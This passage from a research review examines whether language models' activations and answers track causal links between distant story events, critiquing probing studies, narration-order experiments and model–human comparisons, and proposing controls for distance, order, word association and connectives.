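ALBERT uses the same 64 attention heads in every layer, which makes it possible to follow one head through the model. In 23 of them, swapping the output had a significant effect in at least one layer. The researchers pieced together a rough route:

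1. Heads 8 and 11 carry information from "successful" to other parts of the sentence. In one example, these included a comma, which may serve as a place to collect information about a phrase.
2. Heads 45 and 53 pass it on to the two names.
3. In the last layer, head 60 attends from the masked pronoun to one of the names, which decides the answer.

In the first of two controls, the two sentences ended in near-synonyms, "accessible" and "available", so the pronoun referred to the same person in both. Swapping activations had no significant effect, so a change of word alone isn't enough to produce the earlier result.

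The second control tested whether ALBERT uses the same route to resolve any pronoun. The researchers changed Paul to "they" and hid the last word, so that only "weren't" or "wasn't" showed whom the pronoun referred to. Here the information went more directly from the verb to the pronoun, and from about layer 7, swaps at the pronoun had the largest effect. Several heads mattered in only one of the two conditions. ALBERT therefore seems to have partly separate routes for grammar and for knowledge of the situation.

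Some of that difference could come from distance, however. The grammatical cue is always on the verb right after the pronoun, whereas the word that shows what the pronoun refers to in a Winograd sentence can be further away.

Yamakoshi and colleagues do not conclude that ALBERT has a situation model. It might instead rely on which word suits which name, just as "was tasty" suits a pie better than a boat regardless of the rest of the sentence, though a further analysis suggested that this was unlikely to explain their results. They also point out that resolving a pronoun may take only an extremely minimal situation model. Swapping one activation at a time can also miss an attention head if another head does the same job.

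The experiment has other limits as evidence about links between distant events. Each test is a single sentence. The answer is a person, not a cause, so the experiment doesn't directly test any of the three levels. A masked model can also use later words, so "successful" can influence the pronoun before it. A decoder can't do this and would have to connect the two when it reached "successful" or later.

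### Recovering a story's graph from activations

The third level has had very little attention. In *Linear Causal Representation Learning by Topological Ordering, Pruning, and Disentanglement*, Chen, Liu and Wang (2026) try to recover a graph from a language model's activations for whole stories, as a small demonstration of a statistical method.

They had GPT-4 and DeepSeek write three types of text: news, fairy tales and plain texts. Each had a background, a condition and an ending. They ran the stories through six language models and saved the last hidden states. Their method assumes that three hidden quantities y, one for each part of the story, produce the activations x:

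y = Wᵀy + Ωz, x = Hy.

W contains the strengths of the arrows between the three quantities, z is random variation that affects each of them separately, Ω scales that variation, and H converts the three quantities into activations. The method takes only x as input and has to estimate the rest, including which entries of W are zero.

That is possible only because the researchers assume a lot. They assume that there are exactly three quantities and that the activations depend on them linearly. They also assume that the same arrows exist in news, fairy tales and plain texts, but that their strengths differ enough between these types. Finally, they assume that the random variations are independent of each other and that at most one follows a normal distribution.

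Chen and colleagues also decided "by common sense" that the right graph has arrows from background to condition, from condition to ending and from background to ending. Their method got 15 of 18 arrows right across the six models and recovered the full graph for Llama Guard, Llama 3.1 and TinyLlama. An earlier method got 8 arrows right.

This result is less impressive than it sounds, because the right graph contains every arrow that can run forward through the story. A rule that linked each part to every later part would score 18 out of 18 without using any activations. A fair test would need stories in which some of those arrows are missing. The researchers also had to decide which recovered quantity was the background and which was the ending, and they chose the matching that best predicted keywords from the stories.

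More fundamentally, the graph describes how three features vary together over many stories, not the causal network of any one story. Nadia's story and a fairy tale about a dragon would get the same three arrows, and the graph wouldn't show that the water is connected to the freezer rather than to the dog.

*Beyond LLMs* (2025) defines something much closer to a causal network, a graph with one node for each major event in a particular story. But it builds this graph from the text, not from a language model's activations. Such graphs could serve as labels for a probe. However, their arrows can stand for order in time as well as causation, and a probe for causal links would need to distinguish the two.

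### The pairwise test on the freezer story

A more modest test would use a probe to identify the cause of one event. The freezer story has four events: Nadia left the freezer door open, she fed the dog, she went to work, and there was water on the floor. For each earlier event, the probe takes the activations for that event and for the water, and scores how likely the event is to have caused the water. The probe's output is the event with the highest score, or "none" if all three scores are below a cut-off.

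A rule that always picks the nearest earlier event would choose "went to work". The correct link starts at the freezer event and skips two events, so a probe that finds it isn't using that rule. But the probe could still be picking the first event in the story, or the event whose words are most closely associated with "water", since the freezer event is both.

Rewriting the story separates these possibilities:

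| Version of the story | Correct cause | Nearest event | First event mentioned | Best word association |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Freezer | Went to work | Freezer | Freezer |
| "Shut" instead of "open" | None | Went to work | Freezer | Freezer |
| Nadia feeds the dog, packs her bag and leaves the freezer open | Freezer | Freezer | Fed the dog | Freezer |
| The water comes first, then work, the dog and the open freezer | Freezer | Went to work | Went to work | Freezer |

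The nearest-event rule and the first-event rule, which excludes the water itself, each give the right answer for one of the four versions. Word association is right for three and fails only when the door is shut. Without that version, a probe that recognises the word "freezer" would get a perfect score. Each version has four possible answers, so a probe that guesses at random has a 1 in 256 chance of getting all four versions right.

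Another problem is that the water is less surprising when the door is open, which might raise the probe's scores for every earlier event. Comparing how much the scores change can help correct for this. Suppose the score for the freezer is 2.1 in the "open" version and −0.3 in the "shut" version, and the score for going to work is 0.4 and −0.2. The changes are 2.4 and 0.6. Subtracting the second change from the first leaves 1.8, the part specific to the freezer. The correction is imperfect because surprise might affect the two scores differently, but a probe that detects *only* surprise should give a result close to zero.

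The story also has a weakness as a test item, because Nadia might have noticed the door and shut it if she had stayed at home. By Fletcher and Bloom's counterfactual test, going to work would also be a cause of the water. Writers of test stories should replace such events with ones that can't affect the outcome, such as a short phone call.

The story should also come without a question, so that the probe can't pick up a link the model made only when asked.

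### Which controls would make a probe convincing?

One story in four versions is only an illustration. Training and testing a probe requires many stories, which must be designed so that the probe cannot rely on distance, order, word association or connectives.

Causes usually appear shortly before their effects, so a probe trained on ordinary stories could learn to use the distance between two events to predict whether they are linked. *Is ChatGPT a Good Causal Reasoner?* (2023) found that when more words separated two events in a sentence, ChatGPT was more likely to judge them unrelated and identified causal relations less accurately. To keep a probe from relying on distance, its training data should contain as many linked pairs as unlinked ones at every distance.

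A model can do poorly over long distances without having lost track of the earlier event. *Do large language models and humans have similar behaviors in causal inference* (2023) measured models' surprisal at an event that conflicted with something earlier in the story. Several models showed no clear reaction. When the researchers removed all the sentences in between, most models behaved as before, so some of them may not have recognised the conflict at all. A test that includes short distances can distinguish this failure from forgetting.

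A model could mistake either the order in which events are mentioned or the order in which they happen for a causal link. *LLMs Are Prone to Fallacies in Causal Inference* (2024) trained Llama 2 models on statements about which event happened before which, then asked them about causes. Even when the order of mention was randomised, the models inferred more often than chance that the earlier event had caused the later one. Larger models did this more, although further training could correct it. Test stories should therefore vary the order of telling and include many earlier events that caused nothing.

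To control for word association, the freezer should appear in every version, including those in which it explains nothing. Swapping the states of the freezer and pantry doors, as described earlier, does this and keeps the words identical. The control is needed because models are sensitive to distractors. *When Context Misleads* (2026) found that distractors in Dutch stories affected surprisal, used as a measure of how well a sentence fit the story, even though probes could extract information about coherence from the models' activations.

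Finally, the stories shouldn't contain the connectives "because", "so" or "as a result", or causal verbs such as "flooded". A probe trained on sentences with connectives might still work on stories without them. That would be good evidence, but researchers would have to show that the probe works on such stories.

*Causal Tongue-Tie* controlled for wording most thoroughly. It tested the second level with short texts about whether one thing causes another. Some described a direct cause, others a common cause of both or only a correlation, and some used the word "cause" where the evidence contradicted it. On Qwen-14B, a probe classified all 24 items of each kind correctly. Removing causal verbs from the direct-cause texts made no difference.

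But the probe depended heavily on the form of the text. When the researchers trained it on one of five wordings and tested it on another, accuracy averaged 67%. In one test, they excluded from training two kinds of items that differed only in what happens when somebody intervenes. The probe then got 8% right on one of those kinds, although the model still answered every item correctly. The probe also read the last token of the prompt, after the model had seen the question. It therefore shows only that the direction can be decoded when the format is familiar and the question has already been asked.

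The table shows which controls each study has. "Partly" means the study varies the factor or holds it constant for some of its items or comparisons.

| Study | Distance | Order | Word association | No connective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eichin and colleagues | No | No | No | Partly |
| Bhattacharyya and Wein | No | No | Partly | No |
| Miao and Kan | No | Partly | Partly | No |
| Yamakoshi and colleagues | No | No | Yes | Partly |
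| Chen and colleagues | No | No | No | No |
| *Causal Tongue-Tie* | No | Partly | Yes | Partly |

No published study appears to use all four controls, and none of these six studies controls for distance. Jung and colleagues probed whole stories, but their labels record what kind of event comes next, not what caused it. There is evidence that models represent relations between neighbouring clauses, and some evidence that they represent direction in short, stylised texts. Studies have not yet tested whether a model's activations link a cause to an effect several clauses later, before the model is asked about it.

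The missing experiment wouldn't be especially large. Each scenario would need 16 stories to cover four distances, two orders of telling, and linked and unlinked versions, so 50 scenarios would need 800. The dishwashing stories in *How LLMs Comprehend Temporal Meaning in Narratives* could be a starting point, since they already place two possible causes at different distances from a surprising noise. All 16 versions of a scenario would have to stay in the same fold.

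Labeling the stories would probably take the most work, because events that are far apart in a story leave more room for other explanations. Several readers would need to check each story, and the researchers would have to drop or rewrite any story in which readers named different causes for the same effect.

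## What happens when a story contradicts common knowledge or is told out of order?

Suppose Nadia owns a freezer that keeps food frozen only while its door is open. If she shuts the door before work and comes home to water on the floor, the shut door explains the water. A model that relies on what it has learned about ordinary freezers will get the cause wrong.

In most stories, general knowledge and the story's own facts lead to the same answer, so a right answer doesn't show which of them the model used. The strange freezer separates them:

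| Freezer | Door | Does the door explain the water? | Answer from general knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Open | Yes | Yes |
| Ordinary | Shut | No | No |
| Strange | Open | No | Yes |
| Strange | Shut | Yes | No |

A model that uses only general knowledge gets both ordinary cases right and both strange-freezer cases wrong, while a model that always answers "yes" gets one of each right. Both score 50% overall, but on the strange-freezer cases the first scores 0% and the second 50%.

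Similarly, stories that begin with the effect can expose a model that always picks the first event mentioned as the cause.

### Generated stories and extracted graphs

Yamin, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *Failure Modes of LLMs for Causal Reasoning on Narratives*, tested three leading models of the time, mainly GPT-4o, on stories that contradict common knowledge and stories told out of order. They had a language model invent chains of events in which each event causes the next, and write a short narrative about each chain, for a total of about 2,500 narratives. Researchers who hadn't seen the chains read 100 of the narratives and reconstructed the right chain 98% of the time. The three models were then asked whether one event in a narrative caused another.

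In one chain, an art exhibition leads to a wine tasting, which leads to a charity fundraiser. The reverse narrative starts with the fundraiser, explains that the tasting made it possible, and then mentions the exhibition. GPT-4o did very well when narratives followed the order of the chain and much worse when they reversed it, because it often took the event mentioned first for the cause. The problem was worse with longer chains, and asking the model to reason step by step hardly helped.

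Other chains contradicted common knowledge. In one, a stressful job leads to lack of sleep, which makes a woman happier, which improves her thinking. GPT-4o again did badly, although these narratives stated every link in order.

Yamin and colleagues repeated the test with chains from CauseNet, a collection of causal claims extracted from web pages. A model wrote the sentences for some narratives, and the rest used sentences from the web pages.

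| Sentences | Cause and effect | Direct question | Step-by-step reasoning | Extracted graph only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written by a model | Fit common knowledge | 99.8% | 99.6% | 99.9% |
| Written by a model | Conflict with it | 67.2% | 73.1% | 98.7% |
| From web pages | Fit common knowledge | 90.9% | 89.2% | 97.9% |
| From web pages | Conflict with it | 52.1% | 57.6% | 93.2% |

For the last column, the model first extracted the whole causal graph from the narrative, and the researchers then read the answer off the graph without asking the model again. This almost eliminated the errors on conflicting pairs, and in the first set of narratives it also made reverse narration as easy as forward narration. But the improvement disappeared when the researchers gave GPT-4o both its own graph and a reverse narrative and asked it the question. They conjecture that building a graph forces the model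 to work through the whole narrative, and that seeing the narrative again leads it to take the shortcut again.

The improvement on conflicting pairs may also come from the chain format, which presupposes that the events are linked and leaves the model to decide only their order. The model can't answer that stress doesn't lead to happiness, as it could if asked directly. The human readers also reconstructed chains, so their 98% doesn't show how people would answer the direct questions. One narrative connects streambank erosion to higher prices through several steps, and some people might hesitate to call the erosion a cause of the higher prices.

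This objection doesn't apply to the reverse narratives, where GPT-4o had to work out the order from phrases like "was made possible because of". Its graphs show that it could read such phrases correctly even when its direct answers were wrong. But a model can extract a stated link from the wording, without the inference that Nadia's story requires. *LLM Cannot Discover Causality* (2025) reports that putting the effect before the cause also worsened the performance of several other older models, especially when the text didn't state the link.

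### Newer models and unfamiliar facts

Newer models still do better with familiar material, though they rarely just repeat what they have memorised. *MemoReason* (Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues, 2026) took the introductions of 100 Wikipedia articles and replaced the names, dates and numbers with invented ones. The questions and the reasoning they required were the same for both versions. When the answer depended on the replaced details, all nine models reasoned significantly worse about the invented version, and the largest drop for any type of question was 15.7 points. Their wrong answers about the invented version were rarely the correct answers for the real one.

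These documents are unfamiliar, but they don't contradict anything the models have learned about how the world works. The drop also may not be specific to reasoning. GPT-OSS-20B lost 7.0 points both on reasoning questions and on questions whose answers the document stated outright, so unfamiliar names may make a text harder to process.

Riddles test a different habit. *The Riddle Riddle* (2026) compares riddles that need a trick answer with versions that have no trick.

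| Model | Trick needed | No trick |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 98.8% | 30.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97.8% | 91.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 96.8% | 48.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 93.5% | 46.6% |

All the models except Gemini 3.1 Pro often still answered as if there were a trick. The two top Claude and Gemini models were almost equally good at the real riddles, so general ability doesn't explain this weakness, and a newer version of the same model can mostly avoid it.

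How often a model follows a text over its own knowledge also depends on the experiment. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) contrasts two earlier studies. In one, researchers replaced the right answer in a passage with a wrong one, and models ignored the passage about 47% of the time. In the other, fluent passages argued for the wrong answer, and models accepted it about 96% of the time. The paper attributes such disagreements partly to how often the fact appeared in training and whether the task calls for the passage's answer or the model's own knowledge. A question about a story can leave unclear which of the two it calls for. "Does shutting a freezer cause a flood?" might be about freezers in general, while "Why was Nadia's floor wet?" can only be about the story.

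Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of What If*, asked six models 220 open questions, such as what would have happened if smartphones had never been widely adopted. The best, GPT-5.5, scored 64.62 out of 100. One recurring fault was premise drift, in which an answer slips back to assumptions from the real world. Another language model assigned the scores, which also reflect missing explanations and badly supported causal steps, so they don't measure how often the models lost track of the premise.

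### Does narration order still matter?

*Evaluating Temporal Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Sakhawat, Sadab and colleagues, October 2026) tested five newer, inexpensive models on 360 narratives. For every pair of events, the models had to choose one of 13 time relations, such as before, after or overlapping. The study doesn't cover causes, but a model that puts two events in the wrong order is likely to get their causal link wrong too.

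In 24% of the pairs where one event preceded the other, the narrative mentioned the later event first. For example, a passage might describe an interview and then mention that the application had been shortlisted in July. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash got 54% of pairs right when the narrative followed chronological order and 42% when it didn't. GPT-6-Luna fell from 44% to 28%, and two other models also did worse. The fifth model gave almost no usable answers. These percentages count missing answers as wrong, and the models lost many answers to formatting errors in long tables.

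The researchers first fitted a regression that controlled for the correct relation and the distance between the events. It showed no significant effect of narration order, but it couldn't have detected one. Each prompt listed the events, and the models had to relate each event to those further down the list, so "after" was correct exactly when the list put the later event first. Controlling for the correct relation therefore also removed the effect of list order, which matched narration order for 93% of pairs.

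Sakhawat and colleagues then separated the effects of narrative order and list order, counting only the pairs that the models answered. DeepSeek was 91% to 92% accurate when the narrative, the list or both were in chronological order, and 74% accurate when both were reversed. GPT-6-Luna showed the same pattern, falling to 71% when both were reversed, although the effect was not significant in its regression. Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite was right only 38% or 23% of the time when the list was reversed, depending on the narrative's order, so it seems to have relied more on the list than on the story.

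Telling a story out of order may not by itself hurt the better models' performance much. They have trouble with flashbacks when the prompt also lists the later event first. A test for causal links should therefore vary both the order of the story and the order in which the question names the two events. Flashbacks are even harder for video models. In *NEST* (2026), five of seven video models did not identify any flashback relations correctly.

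Probes need the same precaution. *Temporal Context Reinstatement Drives Episodic-Like Order Memory in Long-Context Language Models* (2026) identifies a direction in two Llama-3 models that helps them recall which of two things came first in a long text. Removing or amplifying it substantially changed their accuracy. The paper leaves open whether models also use this direction to reason about causes. Even if they don't, a probe trained on stories told in order could use it to tell causes from effects.

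### The Causal Tongue-Tie study

*Causal Tongue-Tie* compares a model's answers with its activations. The questions come from CLADDER, a benchmark of yes-or-no questions about short scenarios with stipulated causal facts. Some scenarios contradict common sense, for example one in which smoking prevents lung cancer.

The researchers trained probes only on scenarios that fit common sense and tested them on 80 that didn't. In nine models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, the probes were at least 96.9% accurate. The models' own answers were right only 35.0% to 52.5% of the time. The researchers concluded that the models encode the answer the scenario supports, but their yes-or-no answers default to common sense.

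The models' answers don't fit the second half of that conclusion. A model that fell back on common sense would score close to 0% on these scenarios and close to 100% on ordinary ones, but Qwen2.5-7B scored 50.0% and 53.7%. Two of the nine models answered "yes" to all 80 questions, and Mistral-7B answered "yes" to 95% of them. They behaved more like the model that always answers "yes" about Nadia's freezer than one that relies on general knowledge.

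The probe and the model also seem to have been tested on different tasks. For each question, the researchers wrote a second version with cause and effect swapped, so that "Does smoking cause lung cancer?" became "Does lung cancer cause smoking?" The probe's task appears to have been to identify which version it was given. Its 96.9% accuracy supports this, because that score matches 155 right out of 160, the total if both versions count. It is impossible on 80 questions, where 77 right is 96.3% and 78 is 97.5%. The researchers scored the model's answers separately, on the 80 original questions, against the correct "yes" or "no".

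A probe could tell the two versions apart without using what the scenario stipulates. It could detect whether the question names the two things in the same order as the scenario, or which of them is normally the cause. Smoking comes before lung cancer whether it causes the disease or prevents it. The researchers acknowledge that question format partly confounds their label. Their results by layer also suggest that the probes detect something simple, since accuracy on ordinary scenarios was already 98.8% at layer 4 of Qwen2.5-7B.

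The researchers report a selectivity of 0.30 to 0.36 over a control with random labels. Accuracy on the real labels was close to 100%, so the control probes must have scored between 64% and 69%, although guessing would give 50%. They beat guessing because each pair of cause and effect, such as smoking and lung cancer, kept the same random label in both versions of the question. Of the 31 pairs, 13 appeared in both the training and the test data, so a probe could memorise their labels. If those 13 accounted for a proportional share of the test questions, a probe that got them all right and guessed the rest would score 71%.

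This control measures whether a probe can recognise which pair a question is about. Recognising the pair can't help with the real labels, because every pair appears in both versions with opposite labels. High selectivity therefore doesn't rule out the more likely shortcut, which is relying on the order of the two things in the question. Researchers could test for this by using scenarios that mention the effect first, as Yamin and colleagues did.

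**The interventions.** The researchers ran three on Qwen2.5-7B, all at the last token of the prompt and in the model's last layer.

1. They found the direction along which the activations for a question and its swapped version differed most, and erased it. Across 30 pairs, this cut the difference between the model's next-word probabilities for the two versions by 96.3%. Erasing a direction found in the same way from nonsense scenarios cut it by 31.7%, and erasing a random direction had almost no effect.
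2. They moved each activation along that direction to the average for ordinary scenarios, and in some tests further. Accuracy stayed between 48.7% and 51.2%, compared with 50.0% before. With 80 questions, the test could easily have missed a change of less than ten points.
3. They took 42 questions the model had answered wrongly and replaced the whole activation with one from an ordinary question it had answered correctly. This corrected 24 answers (57%). Activations from random other questions corrected 13 (31%).

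The first result shows that the direction affects the output. But the researchers chose the direction along which the paired activations differed most, and after the last layer the model only converts activations into word probabilities. Erasing that direction should therefore make the two outputs more alike, whatever it represents.

The patching result is weaker than it looks for the same reason. After the patch, the model gives the answer to the other question, which is also correct for the original question whenever the two share an answer. The 57% therefore doesn't show that the model's activations contained the right answer to the original question anywhere.

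Qwen2.5-7B was right 26.3% of the time when asked whether one thing caused another, but 98.8% of the time when asked to choose which way a causal arrow between them should point. The researchers take this as a sign that the yes-or-no format prevents the model from giving the right answer. But choosing an arrow, like arranging events in a chain, assumes that the two are linked. A model can choose correctly because it's obvious that lung cancer doesn't cause smoking, without accepting anything unusual in the scenario.

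The study's more tightly controlled texts come closer to testing causal content. In the main test on these texts, the model's answers and the probe's were both perfect, so there was no gap between them to explain.

CLADDER's scenarios also differ from stories because they state the causal facts that a reader of a story would have to infer. Here too, the probe reads a token after the question, so it can't show what the model had inferred from the scenario alone.

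### Why can a probe do better than the model's answer?

When a probe outperforms the model's own answers, the model may have computed the right answer without outputting it, or it may just be too biased toward answering "yes". Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, gave a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, 1,200 logic problems, each with several premises and a possible conclusion. Half the conclusions were valid, and a single change made the other half invalid. The model answered "yes" every time, while a probe separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUC of 0.964.

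They then examined the model's margin,

m = log p(yes) − log p(no).

The model answers "yes" if the margin m is above zero, as it was for all 1,200 problems. But m tended to be higher for valid conclusions, with an AUC of 0.887. For example, if m is 4 for a valid conclusion and 2 for an invalid one, the model answers "yes" to both, but a cut-off of 3 would get both right. Villuri and colleagues fitted the cut-off on some problems and tested it on others. A cut-off of about 2.93 raised accuracy from 50% to 81%. Adding four worked examples to the prompt had almost the same effect, mainly because it moved the margins closer to zero.

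So most of what looked like hidden knowledge was already in the model's output. The probe still had a higher AUC than the margin, but the difference shrank from 0.076 in this model to 0.008 in one with 8 billion parameters.

Part of the probe's success also didn't depend on the premises. When Villuri and colleagues removed the premises from the prompt, a probe still had an AUC of 0.817, probably because many of the altered conclusions sounded odd. Without premises, it did best on negated conclusions (0.933). When the change only swapped who did what, the AUC was 0.592 without premises and 0.915 with them, which is good evidence that the model had used the premises. This signal also emerged in later layers than the one in *Causal Tongue-Tie*. Probes had an AUC of at most 0.60 up to layer 4, and about 0.95 by layer 16.

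A wrong cut-off for answering "yes" might explain some of the results in *Causal Tongue-Tie*, since several models nearly always answered "yes". The researchers recalibrated Qwen2.5-7B, but on a set of questions whose correct answer was always "yes". Lowering the cut-off would raise the score on such a set even if the model couldn't tell one scenario from another.

Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability without actionability*, report a similar gap in medicine. Qwen2.5-7B caught 65 of the 144 emergencies (45%) in a set of 400 patient cases, while a probe had an AUC of 0.982. The researchers describe this as a gap of 53 percentage points, but the two numbers measure different things, because the share of emergencies caught depends on the cut-off and AUC doesn't.

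The probe may also have had an easier task than recognising emergencies. Doctors had written 132 of the 144 emergencies but only 68 of the 256 harmless cases, and the rest were real patients' messages. A probe that detected only whether a doctor had written the text would have an AUC of about 0.83. The best intervention corrected 19 of the 79 missed emergencies but made 4 of the 65 correct answers wrong. Basu and colleagues concluded that current methods can't reliably turn such internal knowledge into correct answers, but the probe's direction may also have had less to do with emergencies than its AUC suggests.

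Each explanation predicts something different:

| Explanation | What researchers should find |
|---|---|
| The model has worked out the answer but doesn't express it | The probe beats the model's own margin, even on cases where wording gives nothing away |
| The model's cut-off is wrong | A new cut-off, fitted on other stories, corrects most answers |
| The probe uses something simpler | It does almost as well without the story, or with a different one |
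| The probe does part of the reasoning | It fails when it would have to combine two facts by itself |

The strange freezer tests the last explanation. Whether the door explains the water depends on both the door and the type of freezer, and neither fact alone helps. As in the earlier example of the freezer and the birdcage, a linear probe that can only add up two separate facts gets at most three of the four cases right. So if a linear probe gets all four right on new stories, that is evidence that the model has already combined the facts.

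Researchers could also train the probe only on stories about ordinary freezers and test it on stories about strange ones, as *Causal Tongue-Tie* set out to do. A probe that had learned to detect an open door would be wrong every time, while one that had learned to detect the explanation would still be right. This test only works if the stories are labeled by whether the door explains the water.

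## Where do models and human readers agree and differ?

Researchers usually compare language models with people by running the models on stories that psychologists wrote for reading experiments. The comparison is fair only if people and models produce similar kinds of data. If both answer the same question, researchers can compare the answers. If an experiment measures people's reading times, the closest measure from a model is surprisal, because people tend to read a word more slowly when the model gives it a low probability.

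Reading times and surprisal have different units, so researchers can't compare their sizes directly. They can check whether a change to the story raises both, and whether one change raises them more than another. Even then, surprisal only loosely matches reading times. *When Context Misleads* cites earlier work which found that surprisal from large models trained on a lot of text predicts reading times less well than surprisal from smaller models.

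A probe's accuracy has no direct human counterpart. Researchers train the probe on labelled examples and choose which token to probe. People who slow down at a contradiction have had no such training, and nobody has told them which word to focus on.

### A vegetarian orders a cheeseburger

In 1993, Albrecht and O'Brien tested whether readers notice that a sentence contradicts something from much earlier in a story. A typical story has two versions, and only one introduces Mary as a vegetarian. Both continue with the same sentences about other things, and then Mary orders a cheeseburger. In the vegetarian version, her order fits the sentences just before it and conflicts only with the earlier description.

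Readers took longer to read the inconsistent sentence, so they must have kept the earlier fact in mind or retrieved it. The delay shrank but didn't disappear when the story explained the conflict away, so some of the delay may come from being reminded of the earlier fact, even when the situation makes sense.

De Langis and colleagues took 18 story pairs of this kind from a later human study, wrote seven more with the help of a language model, and ran six models on them all. They fitted the probes described earlier and measured the perplexity of the critical sentence, which rises with its average surprisal per token. They also asked the models to rate each story's coherence from 1 to 7, using 30 variants of the prompt.

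| Model | Probe at the critical sentence | Probe at the story's end | Perplexity alone | Mean rating, consistent | Mean rating, inconsistent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 85% | 67% | 88% | 6.26 | 6.03 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 94% | 82% | 88% | 6.47 | 4.61 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 80% | 68% | 69% | 6.63 | 6.61 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 96% | 82% | 83% | 6.21 | 5.53 |
| Qwen3 8B | 84% | 63% | 77% | 6.17 | 5.00 |
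| R1-Distill-Llama 8B | 85% | 60% | 85% | 6.17 | 5.97 |

All six models gave the critical sentence a higher perplexity in the inconsistent stories, where people also read it more slowly. But four of them rated the inconsistent stories less than one point lower for coherence, and a true-or-false question worked no better. Qwen3 8B, which reasons in writing before it answers, sometimes flagged harmless details as odd, such as a character exercising before and after his walks.

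De Langis and colleagues suggest that a model may lose access to the inconsistency by the end of the story, when it has to give a rating. Llama 3.1 70B fits this idea, with a good probe score at the end and the widest gap between ratings, but other models don't. Qwen2.5 72B had the same probe score at the end as Llama but a gap of only 0.68 points, while Qwen3 8B had a much lower probe score and a gap of 1.17.

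The ratings are also hard to interpret because the study doesn't compare them with human ratings. A person might reasonably give a story 6 out of 7 despite one odd meal. One of the three basic wordings of the question asked for the story's "quality", on a scale from poor to high coherence.

The researchers doubt that the probes detect incoherence, because a cheeseburger is also unexpected for a vegetarian and their stories don't separate incoherence from unexpectedness. Perplexity, which measures how unexpected a text is to the model, sorted the stories about as well as the probe did for two of the six models and better for another, which strengthens this doubt. It would help to add a third version of each story, such as one in which Mary used to be a vegetarian but gave it up last month. A probe for incoherence should then classify the cheeseburger as consistent.

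### Settings and characters

Some of the stories, such as Mary's, contradict a character's established traits. Others contradict the setting, as when Tim puts on old, faded jeans to go to a formal restaurant. De Langis and colleagues found that probes were generally more accurate on the ten setting pairs than on the 15 character pairs. Perplexity also rose more for the setting conflicts. The researchers suggest that models rely more on general knowledge, such as what people wear to restaurants, than on what a story establishes about a person.

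The difference in perplexity between setting and character conflicts largely disappears if we measure the increase as a ratio. In Llama 3.1 70B, inconsistency raised average perplexity from 16.0 to 31.3 for setting conflicts and from 6.3 to 11.7 for character conflicts. The first increase is almost three times as large, but perplexity roughly doubled in both cases. Across the six models, the averages correspond to about 0.89 extra bits of surprisal per token for setting conflicts and 0.84 for character conflicts. The critical sentences in the setting stories were harder to predict even when the story was consistent. The remaining evidence comes from the probes, but with ten pairs of stories, each story accounts for five percentage points.

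De Langis and colleagues report that people don't show the asymmetry. In the earlier human study, people took an average of 1,968 milliseconds to read the critical sentence in setting stories and 1,914 in character stories. The 54-millisecond difference could easily be due to chance.

But these averages combine consistent and inconsistent stories. Although people read the two kinds of sentence at about the same speed overall, a contradiction may have slowed them more in one kind than in the other. De Langis and colleagues had too little data to test for that, so it's unclear whether people share the asymmetry.

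### A cause that the story leaves out

A reader who knows how people bake cakes doesn't need to be told every step. *Do large language models and humans have similar behaviors in causal inference* tested this with 21 stories about everyday activities, each in three versions. In one story, Anne bakes a cake and later adds star-shaped sprinkles.

- **Stated cause:** Anne gets out the cake decorations.
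- **Omitted cause:** The story doesn't mention decorations before the sprinkles.
- **Contradicted cause:** Anne realises that she has no cake decorations.

About 70 words separate the decorations from the sprinkles. The researchers timed 251 people as they read the stories in short chunks, and measured the surprisal that 20 language models assigned to the same later event.

Eight of the models, all versions of GPT-3, GPT-3.5 or Vicuna, had significantly higher surprisal when the story contradicted the cause than when the story stated it. None of the smaller models did. The researchers note that most of these effects wouldn't remain significant after correcting for the number of models tested. But on a larger collection of stories, 13 of the 20 models had significantly higher surprisal after a contradiction, so the smaller set of 21 stories may have been too few to detect some real effects.

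Models and people differed more clearly when the story omitted the cause. The table gives the estimated increase in reading time or surprisal compared with the version that stated the cause.

| Reader | Contradicted cause | Omitted cause |
|---|---|---|
| People | 23% | 4% (not significant) |
| GPT-3.5 (text-davinci-003) | 80% | 68% |
| GPT-3 (davinci-002) | 32% | 54% |
| Vicuna-13B | 25% | 45% |
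| GPT-3 (curie) | 26% | 58% |

People read about the sprinkles almost as fast when the story hadn't mentioned decorations as when it had, and significantly faster than when it said Anne had none. No model had significantly lower surprisal when the cause was omitted than when it was contradicted, and curie's was significantly higher. In the cake story, GPT-3's average surprisal was 20.3 with the cause stated, 27.9 with it omitted and 28.0 with it contradicted.

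The researchers conclude that the models relied too little on their knowledge of everyday routines. They also mention that the contradicted version contains the words "cake decorations", which may make "sprinkles" more likely even though the sentence rules sprinkles out.

Surprisal may also be the wrong measure here, because it depends on whether the model could have predicted the sprinkles. Without any mention of decorations, Anne might just as well have added cherries or sliced the cake. A person can accept the sprinkles immediately without having predicted them, so high surprisal after an omission doesn't show that a model couldn't fit the event into the story.

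A follow-up experiment tested models with a direct question about whether Anne had cake decorations. A newer GPT-3.5 model, which had replaced the ones in the main experiment, was more than 90% accurate both just after the relevant sentence and just before the mention of sprinkles.

GPT-3 (davinci-002) did very badly on questions about the versions in which Anne had no sprinkles, even though its surprisal had risen after the contradiction. It may have been biased towards answering "yes". However, its surprisal could have risen just because the stated version, in which Anne gets the decorations out, makes sprinkles unusually likely, so higher surprisal alone is weak evidence that a model has detected a contradiction.

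Forgetting doesn't explain the results well, since most models behaved the same without the sentences in between. In the preprint of *Do large language models and humans have similar behaviors in causal inference*, removing those sentences reduced the effect in text-davinci-003 to about a third of its size, which was no longer significant. The researchers suspect that the removal disrupted the story.

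These stories test a narrower ability than the story of Nadia's freezer. Baking routinely involves getting out the decorations, so a reader can fill in that step. Leaving a freezer open isn't part of any routine, so a reader who wasn't told about the door could only guess why the floor was wet.

### "Was washing" and "washed"

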